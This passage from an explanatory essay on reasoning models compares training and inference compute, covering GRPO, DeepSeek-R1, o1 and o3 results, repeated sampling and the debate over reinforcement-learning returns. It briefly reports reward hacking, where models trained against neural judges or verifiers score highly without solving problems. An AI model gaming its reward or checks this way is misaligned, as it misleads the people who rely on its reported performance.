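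At this exchange rate, using 1 per cent more compute for training saves 1 per cent of the compute for running. This reduces total compute only while running uses more than training, so a developer that wants to minimize the total should use about the same amount for each.

The result changes little if the exchange rate is somewhat different. If one order of magnitude of training compute saves α orders of magnitude of running compute, the cheapest division is:

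training compute = α × running compute

If α is 1.45, as Villalobos and Atkinson estimated for repeated sampling with few tests, 59 per cent of total compute should go to training. Jones's result for Hex gives 54 per cent. For either training or running the model to take ten times as much compute as the other, α would have to be 10 or 0.1, and none of the measurements was close to either value.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were then training models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each training token takes three times as much computation as a token generated in use. A year of use therefore seems to have taken about as much computation as training one model, although this comparison ignores the different sizes of the models that OpenAI was running.

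The rule depends on the developer still being able to trade compute between training and running the model. If it has already used every known way to reduce the compute a model needs to run, and demand keeps growing, running can take most of the compute. A developer also has to guess demand before it trains the model. And because the rule covers only the total, it allows a developer with few users to use far more compute on each answer than one with hundreds of millions.

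### The rule of thumb against later models

By 2026 there were enough reasoning models to check the estimates from 2023. The philosopher Toby Ord had argued that developers could get around limits on training compute by running their models for longer. Ruiloba Portilla examined this argument in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), during a fellowship with the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He grouped models by estimated training compute and averaged the ten best scores in each group at different numbers of output tokens.

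On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 per cent, and those trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. That is 14.4 times as many, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, although Ruiloba Portilla gave the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25. The corrected figure still agrees with Villalobos and Atkinson's rule, and it almost matches the factor of 15 that Jones had found in Hex.

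The match may be partly luck, because Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens and Jones counted FLOP. A model with less training compute is often smaller, so it needs less compute for each token. If the models had followed the Chinchilla rule, those in the lower group would be about 3.2 times smaller, and 14.4 times as many tokens would take only 4.6 times as much compute. Longer answers would then be a better substitute for training than anyone had estimated in 2023. But most developers now train smaller models on more text than that rule recommends, and many don't publish their models' sizes or training compute. The models also came out at different times, so some of the difference may come from better training methods.

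Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger took about nine times as much compute to train but uses only 5.1 billion active parameters, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller. Ruiloba Portilla compared their scores at low and high reasoning settings, and the larger model did better at every token count. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents.

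These slopes are rough because they rest on only two settings for each model. They suggest that extra tokens replace training best on tasks that a smaller model can already nearly do, and that on harder tasks extra tokens help the larger model more. For all the models he studied, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens, and on most tests that number was higher for newer models.

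## How do reasoning models turn extra computation into better answers?

The models Steinhardt knew in 2023 stopped making progress after a few thousand tokens of reasoning. Developers changed this by adding a training stage after pretraining, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. A model trained this way can use far more tokens on a question before its answers stop improving. Users can also run it many times on the same question, or let it take an action, observe the result and continue.

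### Training on checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each one, and training adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Unlike pretraining, this method doesn't need text to imitate.

OpenAI described its method for o1 only in outline, but DeepSeek published its own in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called R1-Zero, starting from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3. They prompted the model to write its reasoning before its answer, but did not tell it how to reason. For mathematics problems, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for keeping its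 reasoning and answer in the required format.

They left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily check a proof written in ordinary language. They also decided against using a second neural network to score the reasoning, because in long training runs models tend to find ways to get high scores without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

To turn rewards into changes in the parameters, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of G attempts at the same question, and each attempt i gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

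Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first is right. Ignoring the format reward, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

If three of the four attempts are right, each right one gets only 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. A rare success on a hard question therefore has more influence than a routine success on an easy one. If all four are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The standard deviation is also zero in that case, so in practice programmers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty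 in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) does in its version of the formula for right-or-wrong rewards.

Training then raises the probability of the attempts with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. GRPO keeps these changes small by limiting how much a change in an attempt's probability can improve the training objective, and by penalising the model for moving too far from a reference copy, which Guo and colleagues replaced with the latest version every 400 steps. Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, so training also reinforces any mistakes in a successful attempt. The method relies on large numbers of attempts to average this out.

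Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network, about the same size as the model being trained, to predict how a partial attempt will turn out. This is difficult for long chains of thought because the model may later retract what it has written. With its usual settings, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO in a comparison on mathematical problems, but it nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's main benefit is therefore saving the computation and memory that the second network would need.

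### What happened to R1-Zero

At each training step, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, it made about 5.3 million attempts, which took 512 Nvidia H800 chips about 198 hours.

Guo and colleagues tracked the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. The score rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent, and reached 86.7 per cent when they had the model answer each question 16 times and took its most common answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90 to 95 per cent. On the hardest level it rose from about 55 per cent to 90 per cent.

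The average answer grew longer throughout training, reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem, even though Guo and colleagues gave no reward for length. Longer attempts earned more reward because the model used the extra tokens to check its work and try other approaches. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

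At step 8,200, Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both the score and the length of the answers jumped. They attribute the growth in length entirely to the model's own adaptation, which is too strong a claim for this last part of the run. At Steinhardt's rate of 500 tokens a minute, the new limit equals a little over two hours of human thought.

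The method also depends on what the model has learned in pretraining. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, a group of 16 attempts will include a correct one only about 15 per cent of the time, and the other groups give no signal. DeepSeek's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore began with some ability to reason, so its progress doesn't show that reinforcement learning could have produced that ability from nothing.

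Its answers were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The developers made the released model, DeepSeek-R1, by adding examples of readable reasoning, ordinary training on other kinds of text, and a second round of reinforcement learning. These changes raised the AIME score only from 77.9 to 79.8 per cent, but they raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares models' answers to general requests, from 24.7 to 87.6 per cent. No program can check whether an essay is good, so the developers did use neural networks as judges for such requests. They used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking.

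### One long attempt

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much calculation a model can do before it must choose a token. When the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in every later pass. A 5,000-token chain of thought therefore gives it 5,000 passes, each of which can build on the earlier ones. The model can also notice a mistake along the way and go back to fix it.

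OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 was the first public evidence of how much a model could gain from extra computation. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74 per cent on the 2024 AIME with a single attempt at each question, while GPT-4o, its previous leading model, scored 12 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 scored 77.3 per cent and GPT-4o 50.6 per cent. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum level of inference-time compute for these tests.

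Voting was much less effective for GPT-4o. OpenAI's table gives it a slightly lower AIME score of 9.3 per cent, and taking the most common of 64 answers raised that only to 13.4 per cent. One long attempt by o1 did far better than 64 short ones by GPT-4o, although the comparison mixes the effect of longer reasoning with the effect of training.

The improvement varied by task. In blind comparisons, people preferred the answers of o1-preview, an early version of o1, by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some tasks that mainly involved writing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, found that o1 made only modest gains on them.

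Other developers soon released reasoning models, and OpenAI scaled up its own. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, reproduces results in which versions of o1 scored 25 to 32 per cent on ARC-AGI and versions of its successor, o3, scored 76 to 88 per cent. o3 used up to about 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. Developers also increased reinforcement learning. According to Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), o3 used about ten times as much of it as o1, and xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 in July 2025 showed about as much computation going to reinforcement learning as to pretraining.

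### Many attempts at once

In repeated sampling, if each attempt at a question has a probability p of being right, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has probability p of being right, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. With p at 5 per cent, 10 attempts have a 40 per cent chance of including a right answer, and 50 attempts have a 92 per cent chance. Problems the model rarely solves need many more attempts.

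| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how far this works in practice. They had models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times in four sets of mathematical and programming problems, and up to 250 times in SWE-bench Lite, where the task is to fix real faults in software. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt.

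DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open model, solved 15.9 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts, it solved 56 per cent at least once, while the best system at the time solved 43 per cent with a single attempt. On MATH, Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, went from 0.27 per cent with one attempt to 57 per cent with 10,000. But more attempts make no difference if the chance of success on each one is zero, and no Pythia model solved any problem from CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

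The average success rate on a test is a poor guide to how much repeated attempts will help. If the model had a 15.9 per cent chance of solving each problem in SWE-bench Lite, 250 attempts would solve practically all of them. The actual figure is 56 per cent because the model has almost no chance on many of the problems. Brown and colleagues found that coverage c, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, often follows the curve c ≈ exp(ak^b), where a and b are fitted to each model and task. Coverage rises much more slowly than it would under the formula for a single problem, and the pattern is less regular than the scaling laws for training.

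### Finding the right answer

Coverage is only useful if someone can tell which attempt is right. When a computer can't check every attempt, the obvious way to choose is to take the most common answer.

Majority voting only works if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 5 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. With 100 attempts, at least one will almost certainly be right, but the wrong answer will probably win the vote, and with 10,000 attempts it is nearly certain to win.

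On MATH, Brown and colleagues found that increasing the number of attempts by Llama 3 8B from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent. Over the same range, the accuracy of the best of three methods for choosing an answer rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent. Two of the methods used a reward model, a network trained to score answers, but did hardly better than a simple vote. The researchers also read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on simpler problems. Over 90 per cent were sound, so the correct attempts weren't just lucky guesses, and a better checker would have had valid reasoning to identify.

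Automatic tests can also be wrong. In 11.3 per cent of SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave inconsistent results for the same code. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, they rejected solutions known to be correct. More attempts give a model more chances to pass a flawed test by luck. The comparison with the 43 per cent system also favours repeated sampling, because the same tests were used to select the attempts and to score them.

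OpenAI used repeated sampling with o1 two months later. Choosing the most common of 64 answers raised its AIME score from 74 to 83 per cent, and using a learned scoring function to choose from 1,000 answers raised it to 93 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, choosing the most common answer added less than one point. OpenAI also tested a version of o1, trained further on programming, on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points when OpenAI chose the submissions using tests and a scoring function, and would have averaged 156 if OpenAI had chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. OpenAI didn't need to select submissions in that case because the contest's grader identified the correct ones.

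### How to divide a fixed budget

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, published in August 2024, a month before o1's release, Snell, Lee and colleagues studied how to get the most from a given amount of computation per question. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. They chose mathematics because they expected extra computation to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is drawing inferences from it.

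In one study, researchers trained a verifier to estimate, after each step of a solution, how likely it was to end in the right answer. In the simplest method, best-of-N, the model writes N complete solutions and the verifier picks from them. In beam search, the verifier scores partial solutions and the model continues only the most promising. Beam search did better than best-of-N with little computation but often did worse with a lot. On easier problems, more searching lowered accuracy because it found solutions that exploited flaws in the verifier. Some of these solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

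Snell and colleagues also trained a version of the model to revise its earlier answers. Its accuracy improved on average with each revision. But it also turned about 38 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the researchers still used the verifier or a vote to choose the best answer from the whole sequence. Revisions alone worked best on easy problems, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts, presumably because a first attempt at a hard problem is more likely to take the wrong approach.

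"Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" found that choosing the best method for each level of difficulty could match or beat best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation, for instance 64 attempts instead of 256. This figure leaves out the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem, eight times the larger number. The method therefore saves computation only if difficulty can be estimated with much less of it. Reasoning models have since partly addressed this. DeepSeek-R1 uses fewer tokens on simple problems and more on complex ones without a separate measurement of difficulty, although it still sometimes reasons at length about easy questions.

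Snell and colleagues then compared their model with one about 14 times as large, giving both the same total computation for training and use. If R is the number of tokens the larger model will generate in use divided by the number of pretraining tokens, the smaller model can use this many times as much computation on its answers as it normally would:

14 + 3 × (14 − 1) / R

When R is 0.16, the smaller model can use about 258 times as much computation per question, and it did better on easy and medium problems. When R is 22, most of the computation already goes to running the model, so the smaller model can use only about 16 times as much. The larger model then did better on harder problems. On the hardest fifth, none of the methods tested helped much, and more pretraining was a better use of computation. The comparison favoured the smaller model, because the larger one gave only one answer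 to each question and was trained on no more text.

Later experiments supported the main finding, that the best method depends on the model and the problem. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that a model with 1 billion parameters could outperform one with 405 billion on a set of 500 MATH problems if it used a suitable search method and verifier. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) used more than 30 billion tokens generated with eight open models and found that no method was best in every case. For each type of model, though, performance with the best available method kept improving as the compute budget grew.

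### Acting and reading the result

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. It takes an action, reads the result and decides what to do next. The model in *Large Language Monkeys* already worked this way on SWE-bench Lite, moving through the code and editing it over many turns. But it couldn't run the tests and learn from a failure, or use information from one attempt in another. Brown and colleagues suggested adding both abilities.

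Feedback matters more as tasks get longer. If each step of a 100-step task has a 99 per cent chance of success and the agent never corrects a mistake, it will finish the task about 37 per cent of the time. If it notices every failure and gets one more independent try at each step, it will finish about 99 per cent of the time. Real agents don't notice every failure, so the gain again depends on how well they recognise a wrong result.

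DeepSeek-R1 couldn't use search engines or calculators, and it was little better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because testing each attempt took so long. A check has to be fast as well as reliable to be useful in training. Researchers have since applied the same method to agents. *DeepDiver* (2025) used it to train a model to search the open web, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) used it for mathematical reasoning with tools. Agents also need computation to read what their tools return, because all of it becomes part of the model's input.

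### When longer reasoning doesn't help

Most methods stop improving at some point. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, voting and reward models levelled off at around 100 attempts. Ord observes that running a model with 100 times as much computation commonly raises its score on a test from about 20 to 80 per cent, but that some combinations of model, method and test level off below that. Forethought points out that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual computation might not be able to make good use of most of it. Developers have to find new techniques to raise these limits, as OpenAI did between o1 and o3.

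On some tasks, longer reasoning makes answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find such cases. One task describes two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and ends with the question of how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent. When the distraction was Python code, it fell to about 80 per cent. The models' reasoning covered the irrelevant details, turned to the simple answer, and then returned to the details.

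Gema and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. They asked models for more or less reasoning, and they also had each model answer the same question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent as its reasoning got longer, but only in the second test. The model may have written more in that test because it was already confused, so the result doesn't show that length caused the errors. The evidence that longer reasoning causes errors is stronger for Claude Opus 4, because its accuracy also fell when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

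These failures are fairly specific to certain models and tasks. OpenAI's o3 held up better on the task with irrelevant statements, and it improved when Gema and colleagues asked it to reason for longer about the version with Python code. Models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned, so the researchers had to build new tasks. When models predicted students' grades, longer reasoning led some of them to rely on irrelevant details, but a few worked examples largely solved the problem.

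Different training can also help. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that longer reasoning sharply lowered a model's accuracy on questions about sound. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer, accuracy rose with longer reasoning up to a peak of 76.5 per cent. When the training also penalised unnecessary reasoning, accuracy reached 77.1 per cent with only 35 to 40 tokens.

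### Effort settings

Developers let users choose how much a model reasons because the best amount varies so much. By 2025, OpenAI's o-series models had low, medium and high settings, and users of Anthropic's Claude could set a budget in tokens or turn extended reasoning off. Models released in 2026 still have effort settings. Evaluators often report the setting with the score, since the same model can perform quite differently at another setting.

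In the 2023 projections, a task of τ tokens took 2Nτ FLOP, so k attempts take 2Nkτ. The developer still fixes N before release, but users can now change k and τ for each question. Forethought gives the example of using 1,000 times the normal computation on a deep mathematical problem and the normal amount on a question that needs little thought.

An effort setting influences the number of tokens a model uses but doesn't fix it. Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the token budgets they requested and the tokens models used. All the models wrote more when given a larger budget, but not proportionally more, and the amount varied from task to task. One has to count the tokens afterward to find out how much computation a task took.

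## How much of the gain came from training, and how much from longer thinking?

A developer pays for training once, but for tokens on every use. If training takes C FLOP and users then run n tasks of τ tokens each, the computation per task is:

C / n + 2Nτ

With enough users, training accounts for very little of a model's total computation. In Villalobos and Atkinson's example, a popular model needed about ten times as much computation for a year of use as for training. Doubling the training computation, with the model kept the same size, would raise the combined total by 9 per cent. Having the model write 30 times as many tokens per answer would raise it about 27-fold.

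Anyone updating a 2023 projection has to know where the improvement in reasoning models came from. If training made each token more useful, Steinhardt's figures for speed and number of copies still hold, and each copy does better work. If the improvement came from longer thinking, each task takes more tokens, and both figures have to come down.

### One pair of models

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the effects of training and longer thinking by comparing a reasoning model with its base model. He used Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and assumed that its base was the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Anthropic had described Sonnet 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded Sonnet 3.5, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't confirm it.

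Ord plotted test scores from Epoch AI's data against the number of tokens each model generated, on a logarithmic scale. Sonnet 3.7's scores at different thinking budgets fell close to a straight line, so each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points. The base model's score was slightly below the line. The gap between that score and the line at the same number of tokens is the gain from training alone. The rise along the line from there to Sonnet 3.7's best score is the gain from longer thinking.

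| Test | Gain from training, same number of tokens | Gain from longer thinking | Longer thinking's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest chains of thought had about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's answers. The extra tokens added 28 points, or 19 points for each tenfold increase, so the 6 points from training were worth about as much as doubling the tokens. Training added more on GPQA Diamond, where its 9 points were worth at least as much as quadrupling the tokens.

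The line for the mock AIME, a practice version of the exam, can't stay straight because scores must fall between 0 and 100 per cent. Ord used an S-shaped curve instead and still found a much smaller gain from training than from longer thinking. If Anthropic started from a better model than Sonnet 3.5, some of the points in the training column came from that base model, and reinforcement learning contributed even less.

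The split is less clean than it looks in the table, because the base model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. Ord credits the training with teaching Sonnet 3.7 to do so. Most of the 28-point gain on MATH therefore depends on both the training and the extra tokens. His percentages are a good guide to how much of the gain has to be paid for on every use, but they are a poor estimate of how much would be left if Anthropic had skipped the reinforcement learning.

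### Why Ho and Berg found an even split

Two months earlier, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg had studied the same pair of models and concluded that training and longer thinking had contributed about equally. They measured both contributions as compute-equivalent gains, which they estimated from each model family's curve of test scores against pretraining compute. On GPQA Diamond, o1 at its high setting had a gain of about 9x over GPT-4o. Sonnet 3.7's gains ranged from 1x to 100x depending on the test and thinking budget, with a central estimate of about 10x.

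Ho and Berg compared Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking turned off and on to split the gain between training and longer thinking. The two gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

Sonnet 3.7 still reasons in its visible answer when extended thinking is off. In Epoch AI's tests, it wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5 in that mode, and extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attributed the gain from these longer visible answers to training, although they mentioned the problem, while Ord attributed it to longer thinking.

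This explains much of the disagreement. On Ord's line for MATH level 5, using two to three times as many tokens adds 6 to 9 points. Counting those points as gains from training raises training's share from 18 per cent to between 34 and 44 per cent. The rest of the disagreement may come from the unit of measurement, because a percentage point can correspond to very different amounts of pretraining on different parts of a curve. Ord's choice is better for estimating the cost of a task, since a visible token takes as much computation as a hidden one.

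Both estimates depend on one pair of models from one company. Ho and Berg also warned that they had few data points, that the models might have seen some test questions in training, and that ignoring other improvements in pretraining could have made their estimates of the gains too low.

### Reading the slopes of o1's charts

Later in October 2025, Ord asked what would happen as developers used more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of the model's AIME score, one against the computation used for reinforcement learning and the other against the computation used to answer each question. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could see they were logarithmic and judged that each covered a hundredfold increase.

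A hundred times as much computation per question raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent. A hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent, a slope roughly half as steep. With half the slope, the same improvement takes twice as many orders of magnitude, which gives a simple rule:

gain from k times the inference ≈ gain from k² times the reinforcement learning

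Going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Tripling the tokens used per question would give about the same gain as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

The figure of 10,000 is a rounded estimate. Because the rule involves squaring, a small error in reading the charts could change the figure by a factor of two or more. If the rise was exactly from 33 to 66 per cent, for example, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added 16.5 points, and a rise of 60 points would take about 4,300 times as much.

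Ord's best supporting evidence is a chart from OpenAI's launch of o3. It shows the score on a version of the AIME rising from about 26 to 88 per cent as training compute increases by four orders of magnitude, three for o1 and one more for o3. That is about 15.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase, close to the slope in the o1 chart but over a much wider range.

Ord also compared models by the number of tokens they needed. Because o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, his rule implies that o1 would need about three times as many tokens to match it, and OpenAI's charts showed about that. Similarly, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench. This fits the rule if OpenAI increased reinforcement learning tenfold again, but Ord had no independent figure for GPT-5, so the result can't confirm the rule.

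OpenAI probably made other improvements between one model and the next that also reduced the number of tokens needed. If so, these comparisons overstate how much reinforcement learning contributed, and its returns are even lower than Ord estimated.

### When would the cheap gains end?

Such low returns did not matter much at first because developers used so little reinforcement learning. In Ord's example, a model's reinforcement learning takes 1 per cent as much computation as its pretraining, so increasing it tenfold raises total training computation by only 9 per cent. If the model improves as much as it would from using three times as many tokens on every question, the extra training saves a company with many users much more computation than it uses. The table continues his example.

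| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training, relative to pretraining alone | Total training multiplies by, for ten times more reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 11 | 9.2 |

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute used for reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75 per cent of that used for pre-training. At that level, increases still added little to the total cost of training. With Grok 4, xAI had apparently reached 100 per cent, and Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected that another tenfold increase might bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and that further gains from reinforcement learning would be expensive.

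From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each model used about 100 times as much pretraining as the one before. He assumed that matching one of these steps would take 1,000 times as much inference, which by his rule would require a million times as much reinforcement learning. For a model that already uses as much reinforcement learning as Grok 4, this would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres, and running them on five years of the world's electricity.

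The million-fold figure depends heavily on the assumed exchange rate between inference and training. In Jones's experiments with Hex, 15 times as much inference replaced ten times as much training, so 225 times as much inference would replace 100 times as much training. Squaring 225 gives about 50,000 times as much reinforcement learning, instead of a million. A developer already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining couldn't afford that increase either, so Ord's conclusion holds at both exchange rates, provided the slope he read from OpenAI's charts doesn't change.

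### Can better methods change the slope?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a February reply, disputes that the slope is fixed. It accepts that when a model can already solve a task with more inference, adding inference is often more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. Inference may even be more efficient than Ord thought, because he mostly left out repeated sampling. But the reply gives little weight to the figure of 10,000, which comes from a few data points on axes without numbers. It also argues that the cost per use is temporary, since the price of any given level of capability falls quickly.

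Epoch AI also suggests that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the cost of o1 and o3. Developers have probably improved their methods since then, partly by building better and more varied training problems. To show how much the method matters, Epoch AI cites the study by Khatri and colleagues, where the best recipe improved at more than twice the rate of GRPO.

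If OpenAI could double its slope in the same way, the two o1 charts would be about equally steep. A hundred times as much reinforcement learning would then be worth a hundred times as much inference, and the penalty Ord calculated would disappear. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI has done this. Khatri and colleagues worked at a much smaller scale, and their result only shows that a slope can change that much.

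Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how the benefit of reinforcement learning grows. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 problems they had kept out of the training. Its success rate R followed an S-shaped curve in the computation C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply it improves. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours accurately predicted the success rate over the next 50,000.

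Different training recipes led to different ceilings. The software that generates a model's answers and the software that trains on them can give slightly different probabilities. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer to fix this raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Allowing longer chains of thought slowed learning at first but also raised the ceiling, so a recipe that looked better in a short run could turn out worse in a long one.

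The ceiling limits how much reinforcement learning can improve a single model. Khatri and colleagues report values of B of about 2.0 and 1.8 for two versions of their recipe. At those values, going from 10 to 90 per cent of the possible gain takes only 9 to 12 times as much computation. OpenAI's curve kept rising over four orders of magnitude of computation, perhaps because the company could change the model and the problems between runs, while Khatri and colleagues kept both fixed within each curve. A larger model in Khatri and colleagues' study had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning.

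The gain from reinforcement learning depends on the model it starts from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, which is simple enough to allow many complete training runs. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them on worked examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Models pretrained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of the training budget to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew.

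Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. These models are tiny by commercial standards, but if the pattern holds for larger ones, a developer that keeps improving its pretraining will also get more from reinforcement learning, and the amount of pretraining computation that matches a given amount of reinforcement learning computation will keep changing.

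It is also hard to tell from the early part of a curve when it will level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and both fitted almost perfectly. When the researchers continued the runs to 350 steps, using nearly twice as much computation, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions for mathematics were reliable, but those for coding and planning were much less so. OpenAI's straight lines could have bent soon after the charts ended, or continued for several more orders of magnitude.

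### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

An exchange rate between reinforcement learning and inference makes sense only for tasks that a model can do with either. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference, such as many of those used by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. But these tasks usually take more steps, so the newly trained model also has to write more tokens, as Ord would expect.

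Researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways to reason, rather than only making it more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. One way to test this is to give the base model many attempts at the problems the trained model solves and see whether it eventually solves them too.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several open models with their reasoning-trained versions in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematical and scientific problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The base models were also reasonably likely to write the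 same chains of thought as the trained models. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made models faster at finding solutions they could already reach, but had reduced the range of problems they could solve. Training a model on a stronger model's answers did extend that range.

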